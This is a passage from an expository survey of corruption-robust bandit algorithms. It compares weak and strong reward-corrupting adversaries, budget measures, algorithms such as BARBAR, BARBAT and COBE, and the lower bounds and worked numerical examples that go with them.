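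With an adaptive adversary the terms are no longer independent, because a successful corruption in one round may influence the next. Let Y_t be 1 if the learner pulls the arm in round t and 0 otherwise, and let c_t be the change to its reward. The difference between the corruption that gets through and its expected share is

(Y_t − 0.1)·c_t.

The adversary chooses c_t before the draw, so this difference still averages zero given everything before it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence. Freedman's inequality extends Bernstein's to such sequences and gives the same figure of 73, provided the total is at most 500 in every run.

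Without a fixed limit, Gupta and colleagues use a looser version, which bounds the corruption that gets through by twice its expected share plus log(1/δ), a total of about 105 units. The arm's average over roughly 1,000 pulls can then be wrong by about 0.105 instead of 0.073. Adaptivity increases the possible error in this step by a constant factor, but the error still falls in proportion to the length of the stage.

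The total corruption need not be random if the corruptions are fixed functions of the action. *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Convex Losses* (2026) requires the budget to hold for every sequence of actions. Since the functions do not depend on earlier actions, the total is largest when the learner picks the most corrupted action in each round. For such an adversary, a limit on C that holds for every sequence is therefore also a limit on C∞.

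### A best arm that depends on the run

When the score counts observed rewards, an adaptive adversary can make different arms best in different runs.

Suppose a learner picks one of three ads at random and shows it for the whole run. After the first round, the adversary makes the chosen ad pay ½ per round, the next ad on the list 1, and the remaining ad 0. Each ad is equally likely to pay ½, 1 or 0, so it pays ½ per round on average, the same as the learner receives. The learner's expected regret against any fixed ad is therefore zero. But in every run one ad pays twice as much as the learner's, so the realised regret over 100,000 rounds is about 50,000.

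Lykouris and colleagues call the first measure pseudo-regret. It averages over runs before choosing the best arm, while realised regret chooses the best arm separately in each run. If an oblivious adversary fixes every reward in advance, the best arm is the same in all runs and the two measures have the same average. The problem also does not arise when the score uses true means, because no adversary can change which arm has the highest true mean. Gupta and colleagues call that score "pseudo-regret" too, so the term can refer to different benchmarks.

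### Whether watching the past makes learning harder

An adversary that observes past rounds can attack some algorithms much more easily. The earlier attack on UCB1 covered at most 144 pulls of A. An adaptive adversary can predict those pulls, so it needs to remove only about 86 clicks. An oblivious adversary running the same attack would have to remove A's clicks in all 100,000 rounds, which gives a C∞ of about 60,000.

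A learner that randomises can prevent most of this saving. For multi-armed bandits with a known budget on all actions, the additive bound of Gupta and colleagues holds even if the adversary sees everything except the current draw. The attacks used to prove the matching lower bounds require no observation, so adapting to past rounds changes the best possible rate by at most logarithmic factors in this setting. With an unknown budget, their upper bound has an extra factor of K, so these results alone do not rule out a larger difference.

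Results for linear bandits without corruption developed similarly. According to Cheng and colleagues, early work proved regret of order T^{2/3} against oblivious adversaries and T^{3/4} against adaptive ones, ignoring dependence on the dimension d. For a million rounds, that is 10,000 and about 31,600. Later algorithms achieved √T, or 1,000, against both, so the early difference came from the methods of analysis. Di and Gu report that for K actions the best known rate, √(dT log K), also holds with high probability against an adaptive adversary, although they call such proofs "more delicate".

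In contextual bandits, an adaptive adversary's power depends on whether it knows in advance which rounds will be corrupted. Chen and colleagues prove the same order of long-run prediction error whether nature fixes the contexts in advance or chooses them from the history, but nature must choose each context before a coin flip determines whether the round is corrupted. If it knew the flips beforehand, it could present informative contexts only in rounds with false rewards, and the learner would never see an uncorrupted reward for an informative context. In an ordinary bandit, knowing the flips beforehand gives the adversary almost no advantage against a learner that uses the median.

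Some recent papers assume an oblivious adversary mainly because it simplifies the proof. Cheng and colleagues exclude adversaries that respond to the learner's actions. The best fixed action then does not depend on the learner's random choices, and their proof can replace the estimated losses by their expectations without controlling the estimates' variance. Their regret is of order

d√T + d√(TC) + dC,

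up to logarithmic factors. Di and Gu obtain d√T + dC against an adversary that adapts to the history and also sees the current action. For T = 1,000,000 and C = 100, the rates are about 11,100d and 1,100d. The papers score the learner differently, but converting between the scores adds at most 2C. The oblivious assumption therefore does not explain the weaker rate. It does allow a simple analysis of a standard, efficient algorithm, whereas Di and Gu's method for general action sets is not efficient.

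Fixing the corrupted rounds in advance is also convenient for frameworks such as *Taming the Monster Every Context*, which learns by passing batches of past data to a regression routine. The routine's guarantee assumes independent observations from one distribution. The clean observations in a batch still satisfy this assumption if the corrupted rounds are fixed beforehand, but they are a biased selection if an adversary sees each context and reward before deciding whether to corrupt the round.

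### Conflicting names

Wang and colleagues take their names for adversaries from the literature on online algorithms, and these names conflict with those used in most work on corrupted linear bandits.

| Adversary | When it fixes a round's corruption | Wang and colleagues | Di and Gu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | before the run | weak | oblivious |
| Weak | during the run, before the learner's draw | medium, or adaptive-online | weak |
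| Strong | after the learner's draw | strong, or adaptive-offline | strong |

Wang and colleagues call an adversary "weak" if it must plan in advance. Di and Gu's use of the term also includes the adaptive adversary of Lykouris and colleagues, so a guarantee against a "weak" adversary covers more in their sense. Wang and colleagues also use "corruption" only when the adversary commits before the draw and "attack" when it acts afterward, while Di and Gu call both corruption.

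"Offline" has a second meaning too. In Chen and colleagues' offline regression problem, all the data arrive together, and a false response may depend on the noise and coin flips of every other observation, including later ones. Wang and colleagues' adaptive-offline adversary sees the current action but not the future. The malicious adversary of Altschuler and colleagues does not fit on this scale, because its extra power is to choose which rewards to replace, and it need not observe the learner.

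## Corruption before or after the learner acts

A weak adversary chooses its corruption before the learner acts and a strong one chooses it afterward, though both can have the same knowledge of earlier rounds. If the learner chooses at random, this difference in timing can change the unavoidable loss by a factor of K, the number of arms.

### The two protocols

Lykouris and colleagues introduced the weak protocol in 2018. The strong protocol comes from research on attacks, which began with Jun and colleagues the same year and studied how little corruption is needed to mislead a learner. The steps below follow the procedures Wang and colleagues use to compare the two protocols.

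| Step | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner fixes a probability for each arm. | The learner fixes a probability for each arm. |
| 2 | The environment draws a genuine reward for every arm. | The learner draws an arm. |
| 3 | The adversary sees these rewards and chooses a corrupted reward for every arm. | The environment draws a genuine reward for that arm. |
| 4 | The learner draws an arm. | The adversary sees the arm and its reward, and chooses a corrupted reward. |
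| 5 | The learner sees the corrupted reward of its arm. | The learner sees the corrupted reward. |
| Budget | C∞, on all actions | C, on chosen actions |

In reinforcement learning, *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction under different names. Its "non-cheated" adversary chooses the corruption before seeing the learner's current action or policy, and its "cheated" adversary chooses it afterwards.

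### How a random draw dilutes corruption

Suppose a stage lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner draws a certain arm with probability 0.01 in each round, so about 100 times in total. The adversary has a budget of 50 and wants to lower the arm's average.

A strong adversary waits until the learner draws the arm. It lowers the reward by 0.5 on each of the 100 draws, using 50 units of corruption in total, so the average falls by 0.5. A weak adversary has to choose which rounds to corrupt without knowing when the learner will draw the arm. Each unit of corruption reaches the learner with probability 0.01, so on average only 0.5 of the same 50 units reaches it. Divided over 100 draws, this lowers the average by 0.005.

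In general, if the learner is expected to draw an arm n times in N rounds, a strong adversary can shift the arm's average reward by C/n and a weak one by about C∞/N. To lower the average by 0.5, the weak adversary would have to lower the arm's reward by 0.5 in all 10,000 rounds, a total corruption of 5,000. Luck seldom helps the weak adversary much. If it changes a reward of 1 to 0 in 50 rounds of its choice, the learner draws the arm in none of those rounds in 60 per cent of runs, and in more than two of them in only 1.4 per cent.

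The dilution disappears if the adversary can predict the draws. For example, if a learner pulls the arm only in every hundredth round, a weak adversary has the same opportunity as a strong one.

A strong adversary doesn't need to predict which arm the learner will pull, so random exploration offers no protection against it. Jun and colleagues demonstrated this for ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually pulls the arm with the highest average reward and explores a random arm with probability of order 1/t in round t. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the attacker's target, the attacker lowers the reward enough to keep that arm's average below the target's. The learner then pulls the target whenever it isn't exploring. It explores only about log T times in T rounds, and each intervention lowers the reward on average by little more than the difference between the pulled arm's mean and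 the target's, so the attack needs a budget of order log T.

### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues obtain their additive bound with an agnostic algorithm called BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"). It relies on the dilution effect and never eliminates an arm.

BARBAR divides the run into epochs. At the start of an epoch it has an estimated gap g(a) for each arm, which is 1 before the first epoch. It plans

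n(a) = λ/g(a)²

pulls of arm a, where λ = 1024 log(8K log₂T/δ) and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The epoch's length N is the sum of these numbers, and in every round of the epoch BARBAR draws arm a with probability n(a)/N. An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets about 4λ pulls, and one with an estimated gap of 0.1 gets about 100λ.

When the epoch ends, BARBAR divides each arm's total observed reward by n(a) to get an average r(a). It subtracts g(a)/16 from each average and takes the largest result, r*, as a cautious estimate of the best mean. The new estimated gap of arm a is the larger of r* − r(a) and 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of the epoch just finished. BARBAR then discards the rewards and starts the next epoch. Because it keeps pulling every arm and uses new rewards for each set of estimates, an early attack cannot permanently exclude the best arm.

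With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every average is at most

2C_m/N_m + g(a)/16,

where C_m is the corruption in epoch m and N_m is the epoch's length. The first term is twice the arm's expected share of the corruption, (n(a)/N_m)·C_m, divided by its n(a) pulls. The second term covers the noise and a logarithmic allowance for unlucky draws, and λ is large enough to keep both within it.

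In an epoch of 100,000 rounds with 500 units of corruption, the first term is 0.01 for every arm, even one the learner pulls only 1,000 times. A strong adversary could shift that arm's average by 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues bound the regret by considering each suboptimal arm separately in each epoch m. If the arm's true gap Δ is below 4/2ᵐ, the arm gets at most 4λ/Δ² pulls and adds at most 4λ/Δ to the expected regret. If the gap is larger and earlier corruption was slight, the estimated gap is at least Δ/32, and the arm adds at most 1,024λ/Δ.

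In the remaining case, corruption has made the arm look good and BARBAR pulls it too often. The influence of an epoch's corruption on the estimated gaps falls by a factor of eight with each later epoch, while the largest possible number of pulls grows by a factor of four. The possible damage therefore halves each time, and over the whole run C_m units of corruption add only order C_m to the regret from one arm. Summing over arms and epochs gives, up to constants,

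K·C∞ + Σ (log T/Δ(a))·log(K log T/δ).

The constants are large. With 10 arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 12,270, and the first epoch takes 122,700 rounds.

### Where BARBAR's factor K comes from

An example from Gupta and colleagues shows that the factor K does not come only from loose analysis. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. With ten arms and clean data, BARBAR pulls each worse arm about 1.14λ times per epoch. In epoch 7 it pulls the best arm 4,096λ times, so the epoch lasts about 4,106λ rounds.

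The adversary changes the best arm's reward to 0 throughout epoch 7, which uses 4,106λ of corruption. All ten arms then look equally good, and every estimated gap falls to 2⁻⁷. BARBAR therefore pulls each arm 16,384λ times in epoch 8. The nine worse arms add 147,456λ to the regret, about 36 times the corruption. The regret is this large because the attack makes epoch 8 last 40 times as long as epoch 7, when it would otherwise have lasted about four times as long.

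Gupta and colleagues could avoid the factor when the learner knows the budget, the smallest gap or the best arm's mean. They left open whether a learner that knows none of these could also avoid it.

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes the factor by fixing the length of each epoch in advance. In its algorithm, BARBAT, epoch m lasts about Kλ4ᵐ⁻¹ rounds, where λ now grows slowly from epoch to epoch. BARBAT pulls most arms as often as BARBAR would and gives the remaining rounds to the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch.

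In the example, treating λ as constant, epoch 7 now lasts 40,960λ rounds whatever the adversary does. Changing the best arm's reward to 0 throughout the epoch takes ten times as much corruption as before and causes the same regret in the next epoch, so the regret is 3.6 times the corruption instead of 36 times. If the adversary used only the original 4,106λ of corruption, it would lower the best arm's average reward by about 0.1.

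The extra rounds could go to the wrong arm. But for an arm with gap Δ to have the highest average, corruption must have shifted the averages by about Δ, which costs order Δ·N in an epoch of N rounds. The next epoch is at most 14/3 times as long, so the loss there is of the same order as the corruption. The wrong arm can also lead by chance. BARBAT makes this less likely with every epoch, in step with the growing number of rounds at stake. Its expected regret is of order

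C∞ + Σ log T·log(KT)/Δ(a) + K log(1/Δ_min)·log(K/Δ_min)/Δ_min,

where Δ_min is the smallest gap. The last term doesn't depend on T, but it can dominate for a long time. With ten arms, one worse arm with a gap of 0.01 and eight with gaps of 0.5, it is about 31,800 without constants, compared with 25,800 for the middle term at a million rounds.

Other algorithms had already removed the factor K from the corruption term before BARBAT, which Hu and Chen present as the answer to the open question. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* lists a 2021 algorithm for cooperating learners with regret of order C∞ + K log²T/Δ_min. It also lists CBARBAR, a version of BARBAR for choosing several arms at once, with regret of order C∞ + Σ log²T/Δ(a). Tsallis-INF also avoids the factor, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every round. BARBAT computes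 its probabilities once per epoch, which makes it easier to use when rewards arrive in batches or several agents share the work.

### The price of facing a strong adversary

Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor K against a strong adversary. Their proof uses K bandit problems that look alike. In problem k, arm k always gives a small reward ε and every other arm gives 0. Whenever the learner pulls arm k, the adversary changes the reward to 0. Each change uses ε of the corruption budget C, so the adversary can hide C/ε pulls.

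Consider the first (C/ε)·(K/2) rounds. At least half the arms get no more than C/ε pulls each in that time. If the best arm is one of them, the learner has seen nothing but zeros. It has pulled worse arms in all but C/ε of the rounds, so it has lost at least

(K/2 − 1)·C.

With ten arms, C = 500 and ε = 0.1, the adversary can hide 5,000 pulls. After 25,000 rounds the learner has lost at least 2,000. Even if the learner randomises, its average loss is at least 1,000 when each arm is equally likely to be the best, because the best arm is among those with at most 5,000 pulls at least half the time.

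A weak adversary with the same budget can hide the best arm for far fewer rounds. It doesn't know when the learner will pull that arm, so it has to use 0.1 units of its budget in every round. Its 500 units last for 5,000 rounds, during which the learner loses at most 500. The strong adversary uses its budget only when the learner pulls the best arm. If the learner pulls each of K arms equally often, that happens in one round out of K, and the budget lasts K times as long.

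Bogunovic and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of the same order as the one Wang and colleagues describe as new. Di and Gu point out that this earlier bound, for linear bandits, holds for arms with orthogonal feature vectors. A reward from one arm then gives no information about the others, so the problem is an ordinary multi-armed bandit.

When the learner knows the budget, there are algorithms that match the lower bounds for both adversaries. The table gives the resulting rates without constant or logarithmic factors.

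| Bound | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| In terms of the gaps | Σ 1/Δ(a) + C∞ | Σ 1/Δ(a) + KC |
| For any gaps | √(KT) + C∞ | √(KT) + KC |

With 100 arms and a budget of 500, the corruption term is 500 against a weak adversary and 50,000 against a strong one.

Elimination with widened confidence intervals achieves the first rate for a strong adversary. It allows for the full corruption budget on every arm, which is appropriate here because a strong adversary can use its whole budget on the pulls of any one arm.

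For the second rate, Wang and colleagues stop eliminating arms after a set number of pulls and divide the remaining rounds equally among the surviving arms. By then the surviving arms have gaps of at most about √(K log(KT/δ)/T). With 10 arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this is 0.0144, so playing them for the rest of the run adds at most about 14,400 to the regret. A budget of 500 adds another 5,000, again ignoring constants.

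Liu and colleagues note that unmodified Exp3.P achieves regret of √(KT) + C∞, up to logarithmic factors, against a weak adversary. Exp3.P is a version of Exp3 whose regret bound holds with high probability against adaptive adversaries. The guarantee doesn't require the genuine rewards to come from fixed distributions.

### Why importance weighting fails

Exp3 and related algorithms use importance weighting to estimate every arm's reward in each round. They divide the drawn arm's observed reward by the probability p of drawing that arm, and estimate 0 for every other arm. An arm with reward x gets an estimate of x/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to x.

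Suppose an adversary changes the reward of an arm that the learner draws with probability p by c. If the adversary is weak, the arm's estimated reward changes by c/p with probability p, or by c on average, so the estimated total over the run changes by at most C∞ in expectation. A strong adversary acts only when the learner has drawn the arm, so each unit of corruption changes the estimated total by 1/p. With p = 0.01, a budget of 50 changes the total by 5,000. Di and Gu identify this amplification as the main obstacle to using such estimates under strong corruption.

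The two ads with click rates 0.6 and 0.4 show how little corruption Exp3 can withstand from a strong adversary. Over T = 100,000 rounds, a standard learning rate is η = √(log 2/T), about 0.0026. Suppose the adversary erases every click on the better ad, A. The estimated total for A stays at 0 while that for B grows by about 0.4 per round, so the odds of drawing A fall roughly as exp(−0.4ηt). The learner draws A only about log 2/(0.4η) = 658 times, so the adversary erases about 395 clicks. The learner shows B in the other 99,342 rounds and loses about 19,870 clicks compared with showing A. To make the ads look equal, a weak adversary would have to close the gap of 0.2 in every round, which takes a budget of 20,000.

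The total corruption used in the attack on Exp3 grows in proportion to 1/η, and therefore to √T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a more general result. If a learner guarantees regret of order T^α, an attacker that does not know the algorithm can make the learner pull a chosen arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In the easier of the attack settings studied, this takes total corruption of order T^α. The paper also uses Exp3 to show that no attack designed without knowledge of the algorithm can use less corruption in general.

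BARBAR has a similar weakness. In each epoch, it pulls an arm that looks much worse than the best only a small multiple of λ times, and there are at most log₂T epochs. A strong adversary can therefore suppress every reward from the best arm with total corruption of order λ log T.

A learner can limit the damage from corruption by accepting some bias in its estimates. In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) study a problem in which one adversary fixes the genuine rewards before the run and an attacker then corrupts the reward of the arm the learner selects. Their algorithm, ExpRb, replaces the usual estimator with a biased one and has a parameter that controls its robustness. If the learner knows the corruption budget C, its regret is of order √(KT log K) + KC log T.

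Di and Gu's algorithm for linear bandits assigns each action a radius that can grow but never shrink. These radii, rather than inverse probabilities, determine how far a corrupted observation can move a reward estimate, so the adversary gains no special advantage by attacking only rarely drawn actions.

### Timing and measurement as one choice

Liu and colleagues argue that the adversary's timing and the measure of corruption are two ways of describing the same thing. A strong adversary uses a rule that maps the history and the learner's action to a corruption. Since the history is known before the learner draws an action, the adversary can compute the corruption c_t(a) for every possible action a in advance. The learner's draw then determines which of these corruptions applies.

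A strong adversary, which chooses its corruption after seeing the learner's action, is equivalent for the learner to one that commits beforehand to a corruption c_t(a) for every action a. This holds as long as only the corruption of the chosen action a_t counts towards the budget, so that C = Σ_t |c_t(a_t)|. If the adversary also reacts to the genuine reward, each c_t(a) specifies a response to every possible reward.

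Before the learner draws its action, a weak adversary must set a limit on that round's corruption that holds for every action. This limit corresponds to the largest entry in the list of corruptions for each action, and its sum over the rounds is C∞.

In the dilution example, the strong adversary's list lowered the arm's reward by 0.5 in each of 10,000 rounds. The learner drew the arm in 100 of them, so C = 50 and C∞ = 5,000. A weak adversary needed exactly 5,000 to do the same damage.

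The attack on Exp3 has a C of about 395 and a C∞ of about 60,000. It is consistent with Exp3's guarantee on observed rewards because the adversary's list gives ad A zero reward in every round, and under that list Exp3 correctly favors B.

In an application, the choice between the two models therefore depends on what takes the adversary effort. A bot that visits a page to distort its click rates uses up a visit whichever ad appears, so C∞ is the natural measure of its effort. Someone who later alters the platform's click records needs to change only the records of the ads that visitors saw, and C measures those changes.

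A weak adversary can calculate a deterministic learner's next action and set every other entry in its list of corruptions to 0. This makes C∞ equal to C, so all the lower bounds for strong adversaries apply. In a bandit with K arms, the learner's loss is then of order K·C∞ instead of C∞.

Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 0.1, the other nine give nothing, and the learner pulls them in turn. A weak adversary with a budget of 500 can hide the best arm for 5,000 pulls, which takes 50,000 rounds, and the learner loses 4,500 in reward. If the learner instead draws arms uniformly at random, the same budget lasts only 5,000 rounds, and the learner loses about 450. Against a strong adversary, being deterministic does not worsen the learner's regret rate, because elimination with widened intervals achieves order KC without randomness.

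Liu and colleagues prove the limitation for linear bandits, where the corruption term is larger by a factor of √d for deterministic algorithms. Their algorithm resembles earlier elimination methods, but it draws an action from a fixed distribution in every round, whereas those methods specify only how often to take each action in an epoch. This small change lets the algorithm benefit from a weak adversary's having to choose its corruption before seeing the action.

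### Ranking with corrupted clicks

*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) uses the strong protocol in a model of search and recommendation. In each round, the learner shows a ranked list of d items out of K. The user reads from the top and clicks on the first attractive item, and the learner gets no feedback on anything below it. The adversary chooses its corruption after the learner presents the list but before the genuine clicks occur. The learner does not know the corruption budget, which limits the sum over rounds of the largest corruption on any item shown in that round.

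The M²UCB-V algorithm divides an item's click records into blocks, takes the median of each block and averages the medians. A few false clicks rarely change a block's median. The average estimates how often clicks form the majority in a block, so the algorithm converts it back into a click rate. The experiments used data from Yelp, MovieLens and LastFM. In a representative set of runs, the algorithm's regret after 40,000 rounds was 91.6 per cent lower than that of CascadeRAC, an earlier robust method.

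Ghaffari and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is harder to accept as stated. They give a regret bound of order KC + K log T/Δ when the corruption budget C is unknown. With lists of one item, their problem becomes an ordinary bandit with a strong adversary, for which Wang and colleagues show that no algorithm unaware of the budget can have regret bounded by a power of log T plus a power of C.

The conflict probably comes from how M²UCB-V handles an unknown budget. It adapts a model-selection technique that Liu and colleagues apply only to bounds in C∞, and they note that the corresponding result for C is impossible. The bound may still hold if the adversary commits to its corruptions before seeing the list.

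## Known and unknown corruption budgets

A corruption budget is known if the learner is given, before the first round, an upper bound on the total corruption that holds in every run. The bound may be loose, and it does not tell the learner which observations are corrupted. An agnostic algorithm is given no such bound.

Setting the corruption limit too high causes far less regret than setting it too low. For example, suppose an elimination learner chooses between the two ads with click rates 0.6 and 0.4 over a million rounds, with δ = 0.01. It assumes a limit Ĉ and widens each interval by Ĉ/N. The table gives its regret on clean data if the observed averages equal the true click rates. It also gives the amount of corruption the earlier attack, which erases ad A's clicks and fakes ad B's, needs to make the learner drop A.

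| Assumed limit Ĉ | Regret on clean data | False observations before the learner drops A | Regret after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 396 | 96 | 199,968 |
| 500 | 1,858 | 1,589 | 199,470 |
| 5,000 | 12,198 | 13,117 | 195,628 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 123,426 | 158,858 |

If the limit is too high, the learner is slow to drop B, and at Ĉ = 50,000 it never does. If the limit is too low by a factor of about three, this attack succeeds and the learner loses nearly everything it could lose. Wang and colleagues (2024) call this sharp change a "robust-or-not" separation, and agnostic algorithms are designed to make it more gradual.

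### A race between layers

The agnostic algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues extends their two copies of elimination, one fast and one slow, to about log₂T copies, called layers. Each layer keeps its own averages and its own list of surviving arms.

1. The learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and layer 1 with the small probability left over.
2. It pulls whichever surviving arm that layer has pulled least, and updates only that layer's average.
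3. If the layer's confidence intervals now rule out an arm, the learner removes the arm from this layer and from every faster one.
4. If the chosen layer had no arms left to begin with, the learner instead plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

Against a weak adversary, layer ℓ receives about C∞/2^ℓ of the corruption. Every layer with ℓ ≥ log₂C∞ therefore receives about one unit or less on average, and at most order log T with high probability, so all the layers can use the same slightly widened confidence intervals whatever the budget. The faster layers narrow down to one arm early, and results from the slower layers later confirm or replace that choice.

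With C∞ = 500, layer 9 is the first layer the proof can rely on, and the learner uses it in one round out of 512. For the two ads and a run of ten million rounds, layer 9 must show each ad about 3,000 times before it drops B, which takes roughly three million rounds across all layers. If the faster layers showed B all that time, the learner would lose about 600,000 clicks.

A simple opening attack would do much less damage. The 500 units are enough to mislead layer 1, but only about 125 of them reach layer 2, which would drop B within roughly 33,000 rounds. The proof has to allow for every attack, however, and its bound on the regret is of order

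Σ [K·C∞·log(KT/δ) + log T]·log(KT/δ)/Δ(a),

summed over the worse arms. On clean data this is the usual regret with an extra factor of log T, because each layer does its own exploration. Under attack, C∞ multiplies the clean regret, a drawback that BARBAR later removed.

### Testing one guess against another

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turn algorithms that need a budget into agnostic ones. Their method, COBE, runs several copies of a base algorithm, which takes an allowance θ as input. As long as the corruption reaching a copy stays within θ, its regret after t rounds must be at most

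√(β₁t) + β₂θ + β₃,

where the β's are constants of the problem. The adversary is weak, with a budget on all actions. For a million rounds, leaving out the β's, COBE works as follows.

1. It starts one copy for each of the guesses 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, up to about a million.
2. In each round it draws one copy at random. The smallest guess has a probability of just over 1/2, the next has 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. Only the drawn copy acts and learns.
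3. It divides each copy's total reward by the copy's probability, to estimate what the copy would have earned by acting in every round. It then compares the copies in pairs.
4. If a copy with a smaller guess trails one with a larger guess by more than its regret bound and chance can explain, COBE discards the smallest guess and restarts with the rest.

If the smallest guess is at least as large as the corruption, so are all the others, and every copy satisfies its regret bound. COBE's test then almost never fires, so when it does, we can conclude that the corruption has exceeded the smallest guess.

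The copies are almost identical algorithms because each allows for nearly the same amount of corruption. The copy for a guess of 16,384 acts in one round out of 32, so it would receive about 512 units of corruption if the guess were exactly right. The copy for a guess of 1,024 acts in about half the rounds, so it would also receive about 512 if its guess were right. A larger guess mainly means that COBE uses the copy less often.

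Suppose the true corruption is 10,000. The copy for 16,384 is then reliable, and no other copy can be far behind it until the test fires. The comparison has a random error of order √(32T), about 5,700, and the reliable copy's allowance, scaled up by 32, adds about 16,400. The other copies can lose about this much before COBE's test fires. In general, the total regret is of order √T + C∞, up to logarithms and the constants of the base algorithm.

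The same calculation shows why COBE's first guess is near √T. If it started at 1, it would use the copy with guess 16,384 in about 30 of the million rounds, and the random error of the comparison would be about 181,000. Starting at √T adds only about √T to the regret, and the bound already includes a term of that size.

This choice gives up the lower regret that is possible on clean data when the gaps are large. Wei and colleagues recover it with a second algorithm, G-COBE, whose regret is of order

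min(1/Δ, √T) + C∞,

where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. In a bandit, a policy is simply an arm. G-COBE starts from a small guess and runs the copies for a limited period. It then takes the policy that the smallest-guess copy played most often as its candidate. If the guess is large enough compared with 1/Δ + C∞, the candidate is the best policy with high probability.

G-COBE then plays the candidate most of the time and occasionally runs an agnostic algorithm on all the other policies. If the candidate's lead is too small, G-COBE doubles the guess and starts again. Once the guess reaches about √T, it switches to COBE. The method requires a single best policy that does not vary with the context. Both algorithms also apply to Markov decision processes.

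### Many guesses, one set of data

Each copy in COBE learns only from the rounds in which it acts. In contextual problems with many features, a copy that rarely acts may therefore never collect the data it needs about some actions. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty in a problem where only a few features matter and every action uses up limited resources.

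The adversary is weak and can falsify both the reward and the recorded use of resources. If it makes an expensive advertisement look cheap, the learner may keep showing it while the records still appear to be in order. The corruption budget covers all actions and counts changes to the recorded resource use in units of reward, at a conversion rate fixed in advance.

When the learner has a valid upper bound Γ on the corruption budget, its regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) + Γ·T^(1/3) if it collects data through separate random exploration. The rate is √T + Γ if it can rely on data from its ordinary choices, which requires those choices to produce informative contexts for every action. Both rates omit logarithms and treat the model's parameters as fixed, with resource budgets proportional to T. For a million rounds and Γ = 100, the two rates are 20,000 and 1,100. If the learner raises Γ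 to 1,000 as a precaution, they increase to 110,000 and 2,000.

When the learner is not given a limit on the corruption, it uses Shared-Grid, which fits one set of estimates to a common history for all guesses of the limit. The guesses differ only in how wide they make the confidence intervals. Different widths can lead to different recommended actions, so a master algorithm chooses which recommendation to follow.

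Even on clean data, the regret bound for Shared-Grid adds two terms to the earlier T^(2/3) or √T, one for an initial phase and one for the master's regret from comparing the guesses. The √T bound also requires the actions played to cover those recommended under the various guesses. Whether or not the learner knows the corruption budget, recorded use never exceeds the resource budgets, and true use exceeds them by at most the total falsification of the resource records.

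### Why a strong adversary defeats a fast agnostic learner

Random subsampling does not protect the layered race from a strong adversary. Once the fast layers have dropped the best arm, only slower layers still pull it, and the adversary can use its whole budget on those pulls.

Bogunovic and colleagues proved that for any algorithm that guarantees regret of at most R on clean data, a strong adversary with a budget of 2R can force linear regret. The proof uses two noiseless problems, each with two arms.

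| | Reward of arm 1 | Reward of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, clean | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Second problem, before corruption | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Second problem, as the learner sees it | 1/4 | 1/8 |

In the first problem, arm 1 is better, and each pull of arm 2 adds 1/8 to the regret. Since the regret is at most R, the learner pulls arm 2 at most 8R times.

In the second problem, arm 2 is better. Whenever the learner pulls it, the adversary lowers the reward from 3/8 to 1/8, which uses 1/4 of a unit of its budget, so a budget of 2R allows 8R such changes. The learner's observations are the same as in the first problem, so it again pulls arm 2 at most 8R times, and the adversary stays within its budget. The learner pulls arm 1 in all the other rounds and loses 1/8 each time. If R is at most T/16, the regret is at least T/16.

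For a million rounds and R = √(2T), or 1,414, the adversary needs 2,828 units and the learner loses at least 123,586.

The original proof is for linear bandits and changes arm 2's feature vector between the two problems. A learner in a linear bandit knows the features, so it could behave differently in each problem. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* keeps the features fixed and changes the unknown weights instead, so the learner can't use the features to distinguish the problems.

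The argument also extends to d arms. On clean data, at least one of the d − 1 worse arms gets no more than 8R/(d − 1) pulls on average, and the adversary hides the case in which that arm is actually the best. A budget of about 4R/(d − 1) is enough to cause linear regret with probability at least ½. With ten arms and R = 3,162, this budget is about 1,405 units.

A learner that knows the budget can protect itself by accepting more regret on clean data. An adversary with budget C can disguise the rewards from 4C pulls of arm 2, so the learner has to pull arm 2 more than 4C times before it can safely rule it out. In the first problem, those pulls add C/2 to the regret. An agnostic learner with very low regret on clean data has not pulled arm 2 often enough to be safe.

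### The price in exponents

Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper turns this result into a restriction on regret bounds. Suppose an agnostic algorithm has regret of order T^α + C^β for every C. Its clean regret is of order T^α, so a budget of the same order can make its regret linear. Substituting C = T^α, the bound becomes T^α + T^(αβ), and this can be of order T only if αβ is at least 1. Hence

β ≥ 1/α.

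If the clean regret is of order √T, the corruption term must be at least of order C². It can be as low as C^1.5 if the clean regret is T^(2/3), and C^(4/3) if the clean regret is T^(3/4). The same substitution, C = T^α, in a bound of the form T^α·C^β gives β ≥ 1/α − 1.

The argument shows how much corruption makes linear regret unavoidable, but it does not prove that an algorithm with √T clean regret must incur C² regret at every smaller amount of corruption.

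### An allowance that shrinks

PE-WR, the algorithm in the same paper, has a C² term. It adapts to ordinary bandits a method that Bogunovic and colleagues developed for linear ones. It runs elimination in phases that double in length and computes new averages in each phase. In phase h, counting from 0, it widens the intervals for an assumed corruption of

min(√T/K, 2^(H−h−1)),

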